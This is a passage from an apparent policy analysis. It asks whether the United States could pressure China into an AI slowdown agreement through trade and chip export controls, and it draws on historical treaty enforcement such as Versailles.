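| Accept a deal that keeps it permanently second | 2 | 2 |

On these numbers, China prefers to race if there is no threat. If it believes the threat, it prefers the deal that lets it stay close, but would still reject permanent second place, so Washington needs both pressure and acceptable terms. It is plausible that China would reject second place, because Beijing strongly objects to American technological dominance, but nobody has tested this with a formal offer. Chinese leaders might accept a lower limit in return for other gains, as Japan did in 1922, or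 refuse even equal limits because they doubt the danger.

Recent experience gives Chinese leaders reason to doubt the threat itself. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, Trump backed down from his trade war in 2025 after effective Chinese retaliation. The two governments then reached a truce in which Beijing guaranteed supplies of rare earths, which manufacturers need for missiles and drones, in return for lower tariffs. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* adds that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. Broad trade restrictions could therefore slow American AI as well.

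Restricting chips would put more direct pressure on China's AI companies, but Washington already does this. It can offer to relax the controls or threaten to tighten them, though each new restriction leaves less to threaten. The offer may become harder to make, since GZERO Media expects Congress to add further export controls to the annual defence bill. If Congress wrote the controls into law, a president might be unable to promise Beijing that they would end once China complied.

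### When threats look like containment

Threatening to damage China's economy or its AI companies unless China accepts a limit would seem to confirm Chinese state media's claim that a slowdown is meant to hold the country back. Chinese officials who favour cooperation would find it harder to defend a deal that looked like surrender, and Beijing might spend even more on making its own chips.

The United States could partly answer this suspicion by making the penalty conditional, so that unlike containment it would end when China complied. To show the difference, Washington would have to state its conditions in advance, lift restrictions when China met them and accept the same limits itself. It could also accept that China would have its own means of enforcement. If the United States broke the agreement, Beijing could restrict rare earths or data centre components, just as Washington could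 restrict chips if China broke it.

Pressure may still produce an agreement that China has little desire to keep. Koch and colleagues conclude that governments are more likely to violate agreements they were forced to accept, and cite Germany, which evaded the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles. They also find that threatening military action was often the most effective way to make such governments comply. But by 1927, Britain and France had grown tired of enforcing the Versailles terms. If throttling did get China to sign, the United States might have to keep the threat believable for as long as it wanted the agreement to last.
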